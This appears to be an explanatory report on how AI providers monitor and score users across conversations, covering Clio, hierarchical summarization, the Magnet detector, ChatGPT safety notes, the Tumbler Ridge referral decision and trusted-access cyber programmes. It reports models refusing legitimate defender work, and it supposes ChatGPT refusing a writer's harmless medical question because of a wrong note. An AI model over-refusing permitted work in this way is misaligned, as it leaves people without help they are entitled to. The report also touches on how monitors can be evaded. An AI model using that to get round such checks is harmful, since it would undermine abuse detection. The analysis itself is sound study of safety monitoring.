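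Anthropic, too, applies some measures to whole organisations. It bases its warnings to API customers on violations across their entire API account. It may also put an organisation on hold because of unusual activity, even if an individual member's account is in good standing. The member can then request a review.

Anthropic suggests that developers warn, slow down or suspend end users who repeatedly break the rules. An app's user may therefore have one score from the AI provider and another from the app, based on different data and with different thresholds. Microsoft supports the same division of work with its report on potentially abusive users, which is separate from its monitoring of the customer.

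Microsoft puts several steps between its own score and a penalty. An AI model may first review a sample of the flagged prompts and responses. If the model's confidence is too low, authorised employees may look at the material. After confirming abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. Unless the abuse is severe or recurring, the customer typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. A customer that runs a security course could explain that 30 students had done the same exercise, which a count of flags would not show.

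### Customers with zero data retention

OpenAI also applies account scoring to customers with zero data retention. When their suspicious cybersecurity activity reaches certain thresholds, the company can restrict either one safety identifier or the whole organisation. Its existing checks judge each of these customers' requests separately, but it can still keep a tally of the results.

Without the text, however, OpenAI cannot go back and look for an innocent explanation. A reviewer could read an ordinary customer's stored prompts and find that ten flags came from one authorised test, but would have only the flags for a customer with zero data retention. A provider that can't investigate later has more reason to stop a doubtful request immediately, and OpenAI applies request-level blocks to these customers as well as the account thresholds. A single suspicious request may return an error, sometimes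 partway through an answer.

Microsoft lets approved customers opt out of human review of their prompts and responses, but warns that its abuse detection may then be less accurate. It tells these customers to be ready to respond to notices to avoid an interruption. An innocent customer who opts out for greater privacy may therefore have more to explain.

OpenAI now has several arrangements that differ in where the text is stored and who can see it:

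| Arrangement | What happens to prompts and responses | Possible review |
|---|---|---|
| Default | OpenAI may keep them in its logs for up to 30 days | Automated and, in some cases, human |
| Zero data retention | OpenAI does not keep them | Automated, while it processes each request |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer stores them | Automated, across related interactions |
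| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI stores them in encrypted form | Automated, with human review only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep those its classifiers flag | Automated and human |

Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review them.

Under Safety Retention, a customer who comes under suspicion can lose some privacy. OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention for certain models from a specific customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first notify the customer in writing. It may then keep and read conversations that its classifiers flag, while the rest stay under the previous terms. This gives OpenAI the evidence it needs to correct a mistaken suspicion, but its staff must read material that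 the customer had arranged to keep from them.

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention remains the default for the company's strongest models, including the versions released in November 2026. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal business applications until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's scheme for customer-held storage, is ready. Real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply, and Anthropic may withdraw the option in response to misuse.

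The two companies' newer schemes also differ in who receives the result. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI gets a limited signal about the type of risk, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can investigate the alert in its own systems and choose whether to share the underlying text in an appeal. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send flags directly to the customer's staff, without needing Anthropic employees to review them. A bank's security team, for example, can quickly find out whether an employee had permission to test a payment system, which a classifier may be unable to tell from the text. The arrangement offers much less protection if the people who receive the flags are involved in the misuse.

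## What looking across conversations catches and what it misses

The main safety argument for person-level scoring is that some misuse shows only in a pattern across conversations. Several published tools find such misuse. But a provider can sometimes find a pattern without rating each user, and some patterns are spread so thinly over many accounts that a score for any one account would miss them.

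### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024 Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer, including clicking on things. Anthropic can learn almost nothing about a user's purpose from a request to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which produces fake clicks to defraud advertising systems. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe how Anthropic tries to tell the two apart.

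First, a model summarises each interaction, recording what the user seemed to want and whether anything happened in the real world. This can shrink hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. Hundreds of these summaries then fit into a single prompt, and a model writes a second summary of the whole batch. This second summary breaks the activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions for a human to check.

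Two accounts might each ask for 400 clicks in a week. If nearly all the short summaries for one account describe the checkout button of a single unfinished online shop, the summary of those summaries will describe a testing job. If the other account's short summaries describe adverts on hundreds of unrelated sites, its overall summary will describe something like a click farm. A request-level classifier would probably pass every click from both accounts, so a count of flags would be zero for each.

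The method can also find harms that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic gives the summarising model a description of expected harms but also tells it to flag anything else overtly harmful. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the description for computer use had not covered.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the short summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. At that rate, about 12 summaries in a batch of 300 would be too inaccurate for that decision. Those errors hardly matter in detecting a click farm, because the other 288 summaries still show the pattern, but they matter more when the verdict depends on one conversation, such as one in which a user explains that the poisoning they asked about is a scene in a novel.

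Human review is supposed to catch such errors before Anthropic warns or bans anyone. A reviewer reads the second summary first and, if it points to a violation, reads the cited prompts and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues call the second summaries highly reliable but give no error rate. The procedure is better at correcting false alarms than at finding missed violations, because a reviewer who sees a harmless-looking summary has no reason to open the conversations behind it.

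Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour the system found in its first months was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. This is some evidence that the method can find abuse that builds up over many interactions, but little evidence of how well it would work against a skilled and dangerous user.

Anthropic could summarise any batch of interactions this way, such as everything that involved one website, without rating anybody. In practice, it most often batches a single user's interactions and has the model assign the result to a tier of harm. That amounts to an account score, but unlike a bare number, it comes with a written explanation and citations that a reviewer can check.

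### Patterns that no single account contains

Another Anthropic system, *Clio*, groups similar conversations from across the traffic, regardless of who had them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first extracts a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic. The system converts a description of the topic into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups conversations with similar embeddings, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

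In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords about the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and working together to produce spam, and removed them. Clio also exposed accounts that resold access to Claude without permission, and a network that used the same complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic says it generally does not remove an account for a single violation of that kind, and that it acted because the accounts were coordinated.

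The keyword case supports looking for patterns but is a poor argument for scoring people. If no conversation drew a flag, a score based on flags would have rated every account in the network as safe. The distillation campaigns against Claude, which spread millions of exchanges over thousands of accounts, posed the same difficulty. In both cases, the evidence was the similarity between accounts.

Clio's best-known accuracy figure, 94%, measures how well it sorts conversations by topic. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The researchers do not estimate what share of coordinated abuse Clio catches, and they warn that it cannot prove that a type of abuse is absent.

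Clio also needs many similar conversations to form a group, so the researchers say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, such as one person planning one attack. A group can also be innocent, since thirty students who paste their teacher's prompt into thirty accounts may look much like a small network of automated accounts. Anthropic therefore does not automatically ban or restrict accounts based on a Clio group alone.

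When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it discards groups that contain too few accounts and removes any summary that includes private details. Anthropic switches off those protections for safety investigations, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Clio can therefore find a pattern without rating every user, but people in a suspicious group lose much of the privacy that the research version provides.

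The same grouping helps Anthropic find mistakes in its request-level classifiers. The researchers had a model rate how worrying conversations were and compared these ratings with the classifiers' flags, group by group. The two mostly agreed (the correlation was 0.71), but the classifiers wrongly flagged several groups of harmless conversations, including those of people asking for help with job applications, programmers asking about networks or security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics.

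False flags can accumulate in an account's score week after week, as they would for a security teacher. A reviewer who looks at one player's account might clear that player, but a provider that sees the same flag on thousands of players can correct the classifier and clear them all.

### Tracking what an account has obtained

The remaining case is a patient individual who works alone and whose conversations each look acceptable. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, designed a detector for this case. It records what a user has obtained from the model and ignores the reasons the user gave.

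Experts first divide each type of attack into the components it requires. For phishing, these might include a page that collects passwords and an email template. After each session, a language model reads only the AI's outputs and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). The detector combines the sessions with the logical operation OR, so a component stays marked once the user has obtained it in any session:

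V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Here vⱼ is the list of marks for session j, and V is the user's inventory. The detector flags the user when the inventory covers at least a chosen share of any attack's components. For example, suppose an attack has five components and the threshold is 60%. If three sessions produce the lists 10100, 00100 and 00010, the inventory is 10110, because the third component counts only once even though two sessions supplied it. The user has three of the five components and is flagged, although no session supplied more than two.

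Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 scenarios, balanced between attacks and harmless cases. They drew on WildChat-1M, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and on failed attack attempts. They compared Magnet with a detector that judges each session separately and with a "compression" detector, which picks the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judges those together. All three used the same language model for their judgements.

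| Detector | Attacks caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Per-session | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Compression | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

Magnet's precision follows from its F1 score of 84.0%, a standard measure that combines precision with the share of attacks caught. Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions at all. The compression detector caught 27 percentage points more of the attacks than the per-session one, and Magnet's inventory added another three. When the researchers simulated attempts to confuse the detectors, Magnet still caught between 62% and 73% of attacks, while the compression detector's rate fell as low as 43%. Researchers who benchmarked monitors with memory in 2025 likewise found that such monitors help but that attackers can still defeat them.

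The precision figures look reassuring mainly because attacks were so common in the test. If exactly half of the 336 scenarios were attacks, the per-session detector raised three false alarms among 168 harmless cases, the compression detector raised seven and Magnet raised six. The false positive rates would be 1.8% for the per-session detector and 3.6% for Magnet, but with numbers this small, the difference could be chance.

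On a service with 100,000 accounts, 100 of them run by attackers, the per-session detector would then catch about 45 attackers and wrongly flag about 1,800 other people. Magnet would catch 75 and wrongly flag about 3,600. Only about 2% of the accounts flagged by either detector would belong to attackers, and each additional attacker caught would bring about 60 more false alarms. Everyday users may be easier to clear than the failed attacks in the test, which would improve these figures. Even so, a provider could use such a detector to choose accounts for closer review, but not to ban anyone automatically.

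Magnet's permanent memory also puts long-standing customers at risk of false alarms. A web developer might have good reasons to obtain any of the components of a phishing attack. Suppose the attack has four components, and the developer has a 5% chance each week of innocently obtaining each one. The chance of holding all four is less than 3% after ten weeks but about 75% after a year. Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to attackers' histories to see whether the attacks became harder to detect, but they did not measure how false alarms grow as an innocent person's history gets longer. A provider could let old components expire, as a score with a half-life does, but that would also help a patient attacker.

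Magnet ignores the reasons users give, which makes it hard to mislead with a false explanation but also means it cannot take account of a true one. A company's security trainer who builds an authorised phishing exercise collects the same components as a criminal. The trainer at least has a specific accusation to answer, because a flag from Magnet means that the account has obtained, for example, four of five listed components. The trainer can then point to the exercise that needed them.

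The study covered only two types of harm, phishing and incendiary devices. This kind of detector finds only attacks whose components experts have already listed, whereas Anthropic's summaries can draw attention to something new. Isak and Dressman also assumed that each attacker uses only one account. They suggest that payment details, device fingerprints or internet addresses might link a person's accounts, but leave testing this to later work.

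### Notes carried from one chat to the next

The methods described so far look for people who are misusing a service, whereas OpenAI carries safety context between conversations to change how ChatGPT answers. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", which are short notes about things a user said earlier that could matter in a serious situation. A model trained for the purpose writes them.

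A user might write on Monday that a former colleague ruined their life and deserves to suffer, then ask in a new chat on Thursday how to find out where a person lives. The second question is ordinary on its own. With a note about Monday's chat, ChatGPT could detect the risk, decline to help with the search and try to calm the user down. OpenAI says it keeps the notes only for a limited time, uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and does not treat them as a general memory of the user. The notes contain no score, but they have a person-level effect because they can change how ChatGPT responds to the same user in later chats.

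OpenAI tested the change on conversations written to resemble high-risk situations. When the signs of danger were spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, gave the intended safe response 52% more often in cases of possible harm to others and 39% more often in cases of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so it's unclear how often the model still failed. If the 52% is relative to the starting rate, safe responses could have risen from 40% to about 61%, which would leave nearly four in ten dangerous cases with the wrong response, or from 60% to about 91%.

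Within a single long conversation, OpenAI's updates improved test results by 16% for harm to others, compared with 50% for suicide and self-harm. One possible reason is that people reveal a wish to hurt someone else more gradually, or across separate chats. But the tests may have started from different baselines, in which case the percentages can't be compared.

The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, over more than 4,000 evaluations. An average of 4.34 could mean that nearly every note has a small flaw or, if the scale starts at 1, that five notes in six are perfect and the sixth is badly wrong. These would affect users very differently.

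A wrong note could lead ChatGPT to mishandle a harmless question. Suppose a crime writer asks for help with a scene in which the narrator plans to drug her husband, and the note records that the user talked about drugging her husband. Two days later, the writer asks whether her husband can take a sleeping pill with his blood-pressure tablets. ChatGPT might refuse to answer or refer her to a crisis line. She would not get a useful medical answer, and she probably would not connect the refusal with her novel, because nothing in the new chat would explain it. OpenAI's announcement does not mention any way for users to read or correct the notes.

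The mistake lasts until the note expires under OpenAI's time limit. OpenAI also checked ordinary conversations and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes. That is reassuring for most users, but it is weak evidence about the few who have a false note and ask a related question. That group could grow if OpenAI extends the method to biology and cybersecurity, which it says it may explore.

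### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The victims were the shooter's mother and 11-year-old half-brother, who died at home, and five students and a teacher at the local secondary school. Around two dozen others were injured, and the shooter died by suicide.

OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), the shooter had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders declined because they concluded that the conversations fell short of OpenAI's standard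 for a referral.

O'Leary, whose letter of February 26 disclosed the shooter's second account, also wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. They now allow that a user may pose an imminent danger without having discussed the target, means and timing in a chat. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police if it discovered that account today. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April.

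The courts are now considering who made the decision in June 2025. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and people present at the shooting filed thirty more complaints in September. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's own investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but the public relations and policy team overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations or politics played any part. A coroner's inquest will also examine the role of AI, along with access to weapons and mental health care, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

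### Detection, linking or decision

Detection worked for the first account. The automated system flagged the conversations, and human reviewers understood them well enough to argue about calling the police. The posts were alarming on their own, so reviewers didn't need to piece together a pattern from harmless-looking ones. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem for the claim that dangerous users can be found only by looking across conversations.

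The failure to alert the police resulted from a decision OpenAI made. The clearest evidence is O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the same account today, since only the criteria have changed. If the plaintiffs are right, the decision fell short of the company's own criteria, because its specialists had already found a credible threat. If OpenAI is right, its staff applied a standard that was too narrow. A more accurate account score would not have solved either problem, because the account had already reached the people with the power to act.

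The decision was harder to get right at the time than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI's reviewers did not know which of the users who write about gun violence would go on to commit it, and the company says it weighs the danger against privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. The police already knew the shooter, had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns from it. A referral would have given them new information, but nobody knows what they would have done with it or whether it would have prevented the attack.

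OpenAI may have missed another chance to report the account, depending on when it loosened its criteria. O'Leary's letter, written 16 days after the attack, describes changes made over the previous several months. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when they took effect and got no answer. If the looser criteria were in force before February 10, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned and might have reported this one in time. To do that, it would have had to keep the old conversations and review them again, and privacy advocates object to that kind of long-term retention.

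OpenAI failed to link the second account to a person it had judged dangerous enough to ban, and treated that person as a new customer. OpenAI says it had a safeguard against returning users, but the families' lawsuits, quoted by Futurism, claim that it did not exist. An account score, an inventory like Magnet's or a note carried between chats could have helped only if OpenAI had connected it to the new account.

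Linking the accounts would also have given OpenAI a second chance to decide. Reviewers who were unsure in June could have compared the old conversations with the new ones, and seeing the person return to the same subject after a ban might have persuaded them that the threat was credible. In this respect, the case supports person-level monitoring, but only if it follows the person from one account to the next. That requires identity checks or data about devices and payments, which intrudes more on everyone's privacy than counting flags does.

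Detection may also have failed on the second account, depending on what the shooter wrote there. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) covers a magazine report, based on undisclosed sources, that the shooter continued discussing mass violence on the second account. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. If the report is accurate, request-level monitoring should have raised an alarm even without a link to the first account. In O'Leary's letter, OpenAI commits to reviewing the thresholds at which its systems detect possible violence, but does not say that they missed anything in this case.

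Outsiders may soon be able to judge the case for themselves. OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner for documents about it. But *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that on December 5, 2026, a California judge ordered that the conversations be made public.

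## How verified users get looser restrictions

An identity check might have helped OpenAI connect the Tumbler Ridge shooter's two accounts, but identity checks can also benefit users. OpenAI and Anthropic let people who verify their identity and explain their work use capabilities that the companies withhold from everyone else. Approval loosens the restrictions on a person's later requests, whereas repeated flags tighten them.

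OpenAI began its cybersecurity programme in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which either a defender or an attacker could send. OpenAI acknowledged that its restrictions had hindered good-faith work. In August, many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading companies' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

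### Getting into Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has had two tiers since August 2026, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and turn on a setting called Advanced Account Security before they can start the identity check. This setting requires two secure ways of signing in, including at least one physical security key. Nobody can copy the secret stored on the key, so a thief who learns a password still can't sign in. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count as a physical key.

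Organisations go through a separate review, in which OpenAI may ask about their security capabilities and planned work. It considers every applicant's identity, risk, intended use and potential to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, so neither a valid passport nor a commercial contract guarantees approval.

After approval, an organisation's administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects. In the Codex app, the user then has to switch it on, because it is off by default. Until then, an approved tester gets the same refusals as anyone else. The access covers only internal work on systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test, so a security company can't pass it on to its customers.

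Blue is meant for everyday defence, such as analysing malware, investigating break-ins and checking that a patch works. Red is for advanced research and simulated attacks, and it includes models that OpenAI trained specially for cybersecurity. Users need a further approval for the newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI continues to monitor approved users and still blocks some of their requests. Individuals can lose their approval if they turn off the security setting, remove their only qualifying key or let their paid plan lapse. To regain access, a user has to correct the problem and reapply, and OpenAI does not promise to approve them again. Users who lose approval keep their ordinary ChatGPT account and chats.

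### The same request, opposite answers

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates how the response to a prompt changes when the user is verified. The prompt asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. For an ordinary user, the system either flags the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk or offers safer help, such as a scanner that finds affected versions. For a verified user, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

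In the next prompt, the user asks for a test of the exploit on a live target. GPT-5.5 declines even though the user is verified, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, builds the attack. Neither prompt proves that the user has permission, so OpenAI relies on what it knows about the account.

OpenAI measured the effect of Daybreak Blue on tasks that defenders legitimately need to do:

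| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A proof-of-concept exploit shows that attackers could really use a flaw, which helps defenders decide what to fix first. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission. The percentages count completed tasks, so they depend on a model's ability as well as on what its safeguards allow. But switching on Blue doesn't change a model's ability, so nearly all of the rise must come from the looser safeguards. Under standard safeguards, Astra completes fewer of these tasks than the less capable Sol.

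The figures are strong evidence that the standard safeguards block useful work. An honest defender without approval loses almost all of Astra's help with exploits. But the tests don't show how many dishonest people pass the vetting, which OpenAI would need to know to judge whether the programme is safe.

Even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate OpenAI test of more dangerous tasks, such as bypassing logins or chaining exploits together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, in the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of such requests normally and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Part of that increase came from OpenAI training GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less.

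Few people can use the combination that scored 92%. By late November 2026, OpenAI normally kept Astra on standard safeguards for Blue users and loosened them only inside organisations approved for Red. GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red approval. An independent researcher who has passed every check can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, but not from OpenAI's strongest general models. OpenAI says it is working to extend looser safeguards on Astra to Blue users.

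### Biology and Anthropic's Mythos

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research programme gives vetted life-sciences institutions some dual-use help that the company denies to the public, for work such as developing treatments or preparing for epidemics. Researchers without an institution cannot apply. OpenAI checks the institution and the proposed use, and continues to monitor the work and block the most dangerous kinds of help.

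Anthropic initially limited its Mythos models to selected organisations. In June 2026 it was expanding that group to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). It later opened applications more widely. The current model, Mythos 5.2, has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can use but which has safeguards that limit it in risky areas. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 75.3%, and attributes the gap to those safeguards. Unverified users therefore lose little in most scientific work.

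Biologists apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program. For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, all of which include Mythos:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Up to 75 |
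| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 |

An individual shows a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must prove its professional standing, which it can do with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

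Anthropic is less strict than OpenAI with individuals in one respect, since a freelance bug hunter can apply to use Anthropic's strongest model with fewer restrictions. But both companies reserve most offensive security work for organisations.

### Credentials and inferred trust

A credential is evidence a person has supplied, such as a passport, a testing certificate or proof of employment, whereas inferred trust is estimated, usually from behaviour. The account scores that trigger Astra's stricter refusal boundary are inferred, as is a provider's judgement that a user with a clean history is probably harmless. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists a clean history as sufficient for trusted access, though the "risk considerations" that OpenAI weighs could include one.

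Credentials correct the classifiers' recurring false alarms and give applicants specific requirements to meet. A tester can buy a missing security key, but may have to stop doing the job to avoid resembling an attacker.

A credential is limited evidence of a user's intent. OpenAI says it needs to be surer of each user's identity, targets and permission to do the work before it widens access, and a passport establishes only identity. Checking passports may still deter misuse, because a person who has given a real name is easier to trace and may find it harder to return after a ban. Anthropic's Red Team tier comes closer to checking authorisation, since in-house and government teams must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic still relies on the teams to keep their word each time.

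Imperfect verification can still be very useful. Suppose, again, that 990 defenders and 10 attackers send the same request for an exploit, and the provider helps only verified users. If 600 defenders and one attacker pass verification, the provider will help those 601 people and turn away the other 390 defenders. An easier process would help defenders who haven't applied, but the programme does nothing for those who can't qualify.

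In practice, verification mixes credentials with guesses. An applicant to OpenAI can present valid documents and still be rejected for undisclosed reasons, because OpenAI does not let its support staff override a decision or describe the checks behind it. The applicant then loses the main benefit of a credential, which is knowing what to correct. Anthropic publishes much more about the evidence it wants and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. But it also judges behaviour after approval, and may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

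### Who gets left out

A security researcher described applying to both Anthropic and OpenAI in a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. The researcher worked for a large company but wanted access for personal projects. Anthropic approved the application at once. At OpenAI, the document check succeeded, but the site reported that the account was ineligible or that it could not verify the researcher's identity. A colleague on the same team gained access after a few attempts on different devices. OpenAI's representative replied that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. The researcher suspected a bug, perhaps caused by an earlier application for the organisational version.

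Other users lost access they already had. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a verified user says OpenAI withdrew approval in July 2026 only because a paid plan had lapsed. The user then subscribed to the more expensive Pro plan and reapplied, but the site neither approved nor clearly rejected the new application. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* (2026), another user reports working with Daybreak Blue until August 18 and losing access the next day. The verification page then showed the same message about identity or eligibility.

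These complaints show that checking documents can itself cause wrongful refusals, but not how often verification fails, because people whose applications go smoothly rarely post about it. OpenAI has admitted that a technical error in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual Blue accounts. It apologised and asked those users to apply again, but didn't guarantee that they would get their access back.

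The rules also exclude people even when they work as intended. An adult student can apply to either company as an individual, and Anthropic accepts applications from universities. But a student who wants to practise attacks will usually lack the certificates, clients and registered business that support an application for Red Team Access. OpenAI rejects anyone under 18, so a 17-year-old preparing for a hacking competition can't get Daybreak even to attack a practice machine at home. An unemployed tester may have the skills but no organisation to apply through.

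Some people can't qualify because Daybreak is unavailable in their region. OpenAI tells these users that they can still use ChatGPT. A defender there can pay for the ordinary service and face attackers who use AI, but can't get the looser safeguards. This restriction is hard to reconcile with a remark that Fouad Matin, a cybersecurity researcher at OpenAI, made to reporters. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quotes him as saying that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

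Governments can also impose such limits. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including the company's own foreign employees. As the Substack writer okhodjaev recounts, Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone until July 1. If it had checked every user's passport, it could have kept serving Americans. Information that a provider collects to widen access can therefore make it easier to exclude a whole group, regardless of what its members have done.

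Providers can subsidise users more easily than they can give them citizenship or an employer. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. This might help a small hospital or water company considerably, but it does much less for a hobbyist who finds flaws in free software.

### Accounts worth stealing

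Trusted access also raises the value of a stolen account. In the example above, if a thief takes over one of the 600 honest accounts, the number of attackers with access rises from one to two.

The companies' main defence is to make approved accounts harder to break into. OpenAI uses hardware keys for individuals, and it accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their API keys, the codes that software uses to sign in, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys even in its lowest tier.

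These measures also burden honest users. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may permanently lose their OpenAI account. A security key also can't stop malware that takes over a computer after its owner has signed in, or an employee who misuses legitimate access. Providers can detect such cases only by watching what the account does, so verified users often have to accept closer monitoring in return for fewer refusals. Anthropic requires everyone in its programme to accept data retention, except organisations that already have an exemption for its strongest models. By default, its staff may review what the automated systems flag.

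## What payment fraud scoring and platform strike systems show

Banks have long monitored customers' accounts for fraud, and YouTube and Facebook have counted users' violations for years. Studies of card fraud measure how much an account's history improves detection on real transactions, and the platforms have published figures on how many users break the rules again after a first penalty. AI providers have released little comparable evidence about their account scores.

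### How a bank scores a card payment

When a customer taps a card in a shop, the shop's bank sends a request through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank's fraud model has only milliseconds to score the request. The request describes the event by its amount, time, country and type of merchant. For an online purchase, it may also include details of the customer's device.

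The bank combines these details with the card's history. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) gives an example of each. "Was the customer physically present?" is about the payment itself, while the average amount spent on the card comes from its history. When researchers train a model on old payments, they may use only the history that existed before each payment. Otherwise the model would learn from information the bank could not have had at the time.

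A bank can keep a running summary of past payments, because reading years of statements during each new payment would take too long. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020), a survey of the field, calls this summary an activity record. The record may include totals over short, medium and long periods, or the time since the last payment.

Suppose two customers each spend €400 at the same online electronics shop. A simple measure of how unusual the payment is for each of them is:

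deviation = (amount − customer's average) / customer's standard deviation

Suppose two customers each pay €400 to the same merchant. The first customer's payments average €40 with a standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually vary, of €20. The €400 payment is 18 standard deviations above that average, which is highly unusual. The second customer's payments average €350 with a standard deviation of €100, so the same payment is an ordinary 0.5 standard deviations above average. A model given only the amount and the merchant would score both payments the same.

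The number of recent payments matters too. Thieves often test a stolen card with small purchases before they empty the account. Three €1 payments from a new phone may each look harmless, but they make a €400 payment ten minutes later much more suspicious.

### How much history adds

Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs*, measured the value of history for detecting fraud, using payments from all Belgian credit cards between March and May 2015. The study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Future Generation Computer Systems*. The researchers trained models on payments up to late April and tested them on payments from May 8 onwards, leaving a week's gap because a bank's investigators need about that long to confirm which alerts were right.

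The first version of the model used only the details of each payment and some fixed facts about the cardholder, such as age. The second added the number and total value of the cardholder's payments over the previous 24 hours, and the third added the same totals for the merchant's payment terminal.

| Information given to the model | Online payments | Payments in shops |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.212 | 0.082 |
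| Cardholder's history added | 0.343 | 0.144 |
| Terminal's history added as well | 0.383 | 0.167 |

The scores summarise precision and the share of fraud caught across all thresholds. A perfect model would score 1, while random guessing would score about 0.004 online and 0.0002 in shops, because those were the fractions of payments that were fraudulent. Using the cardholder's history improved the score by 62% online and 76% in shops.

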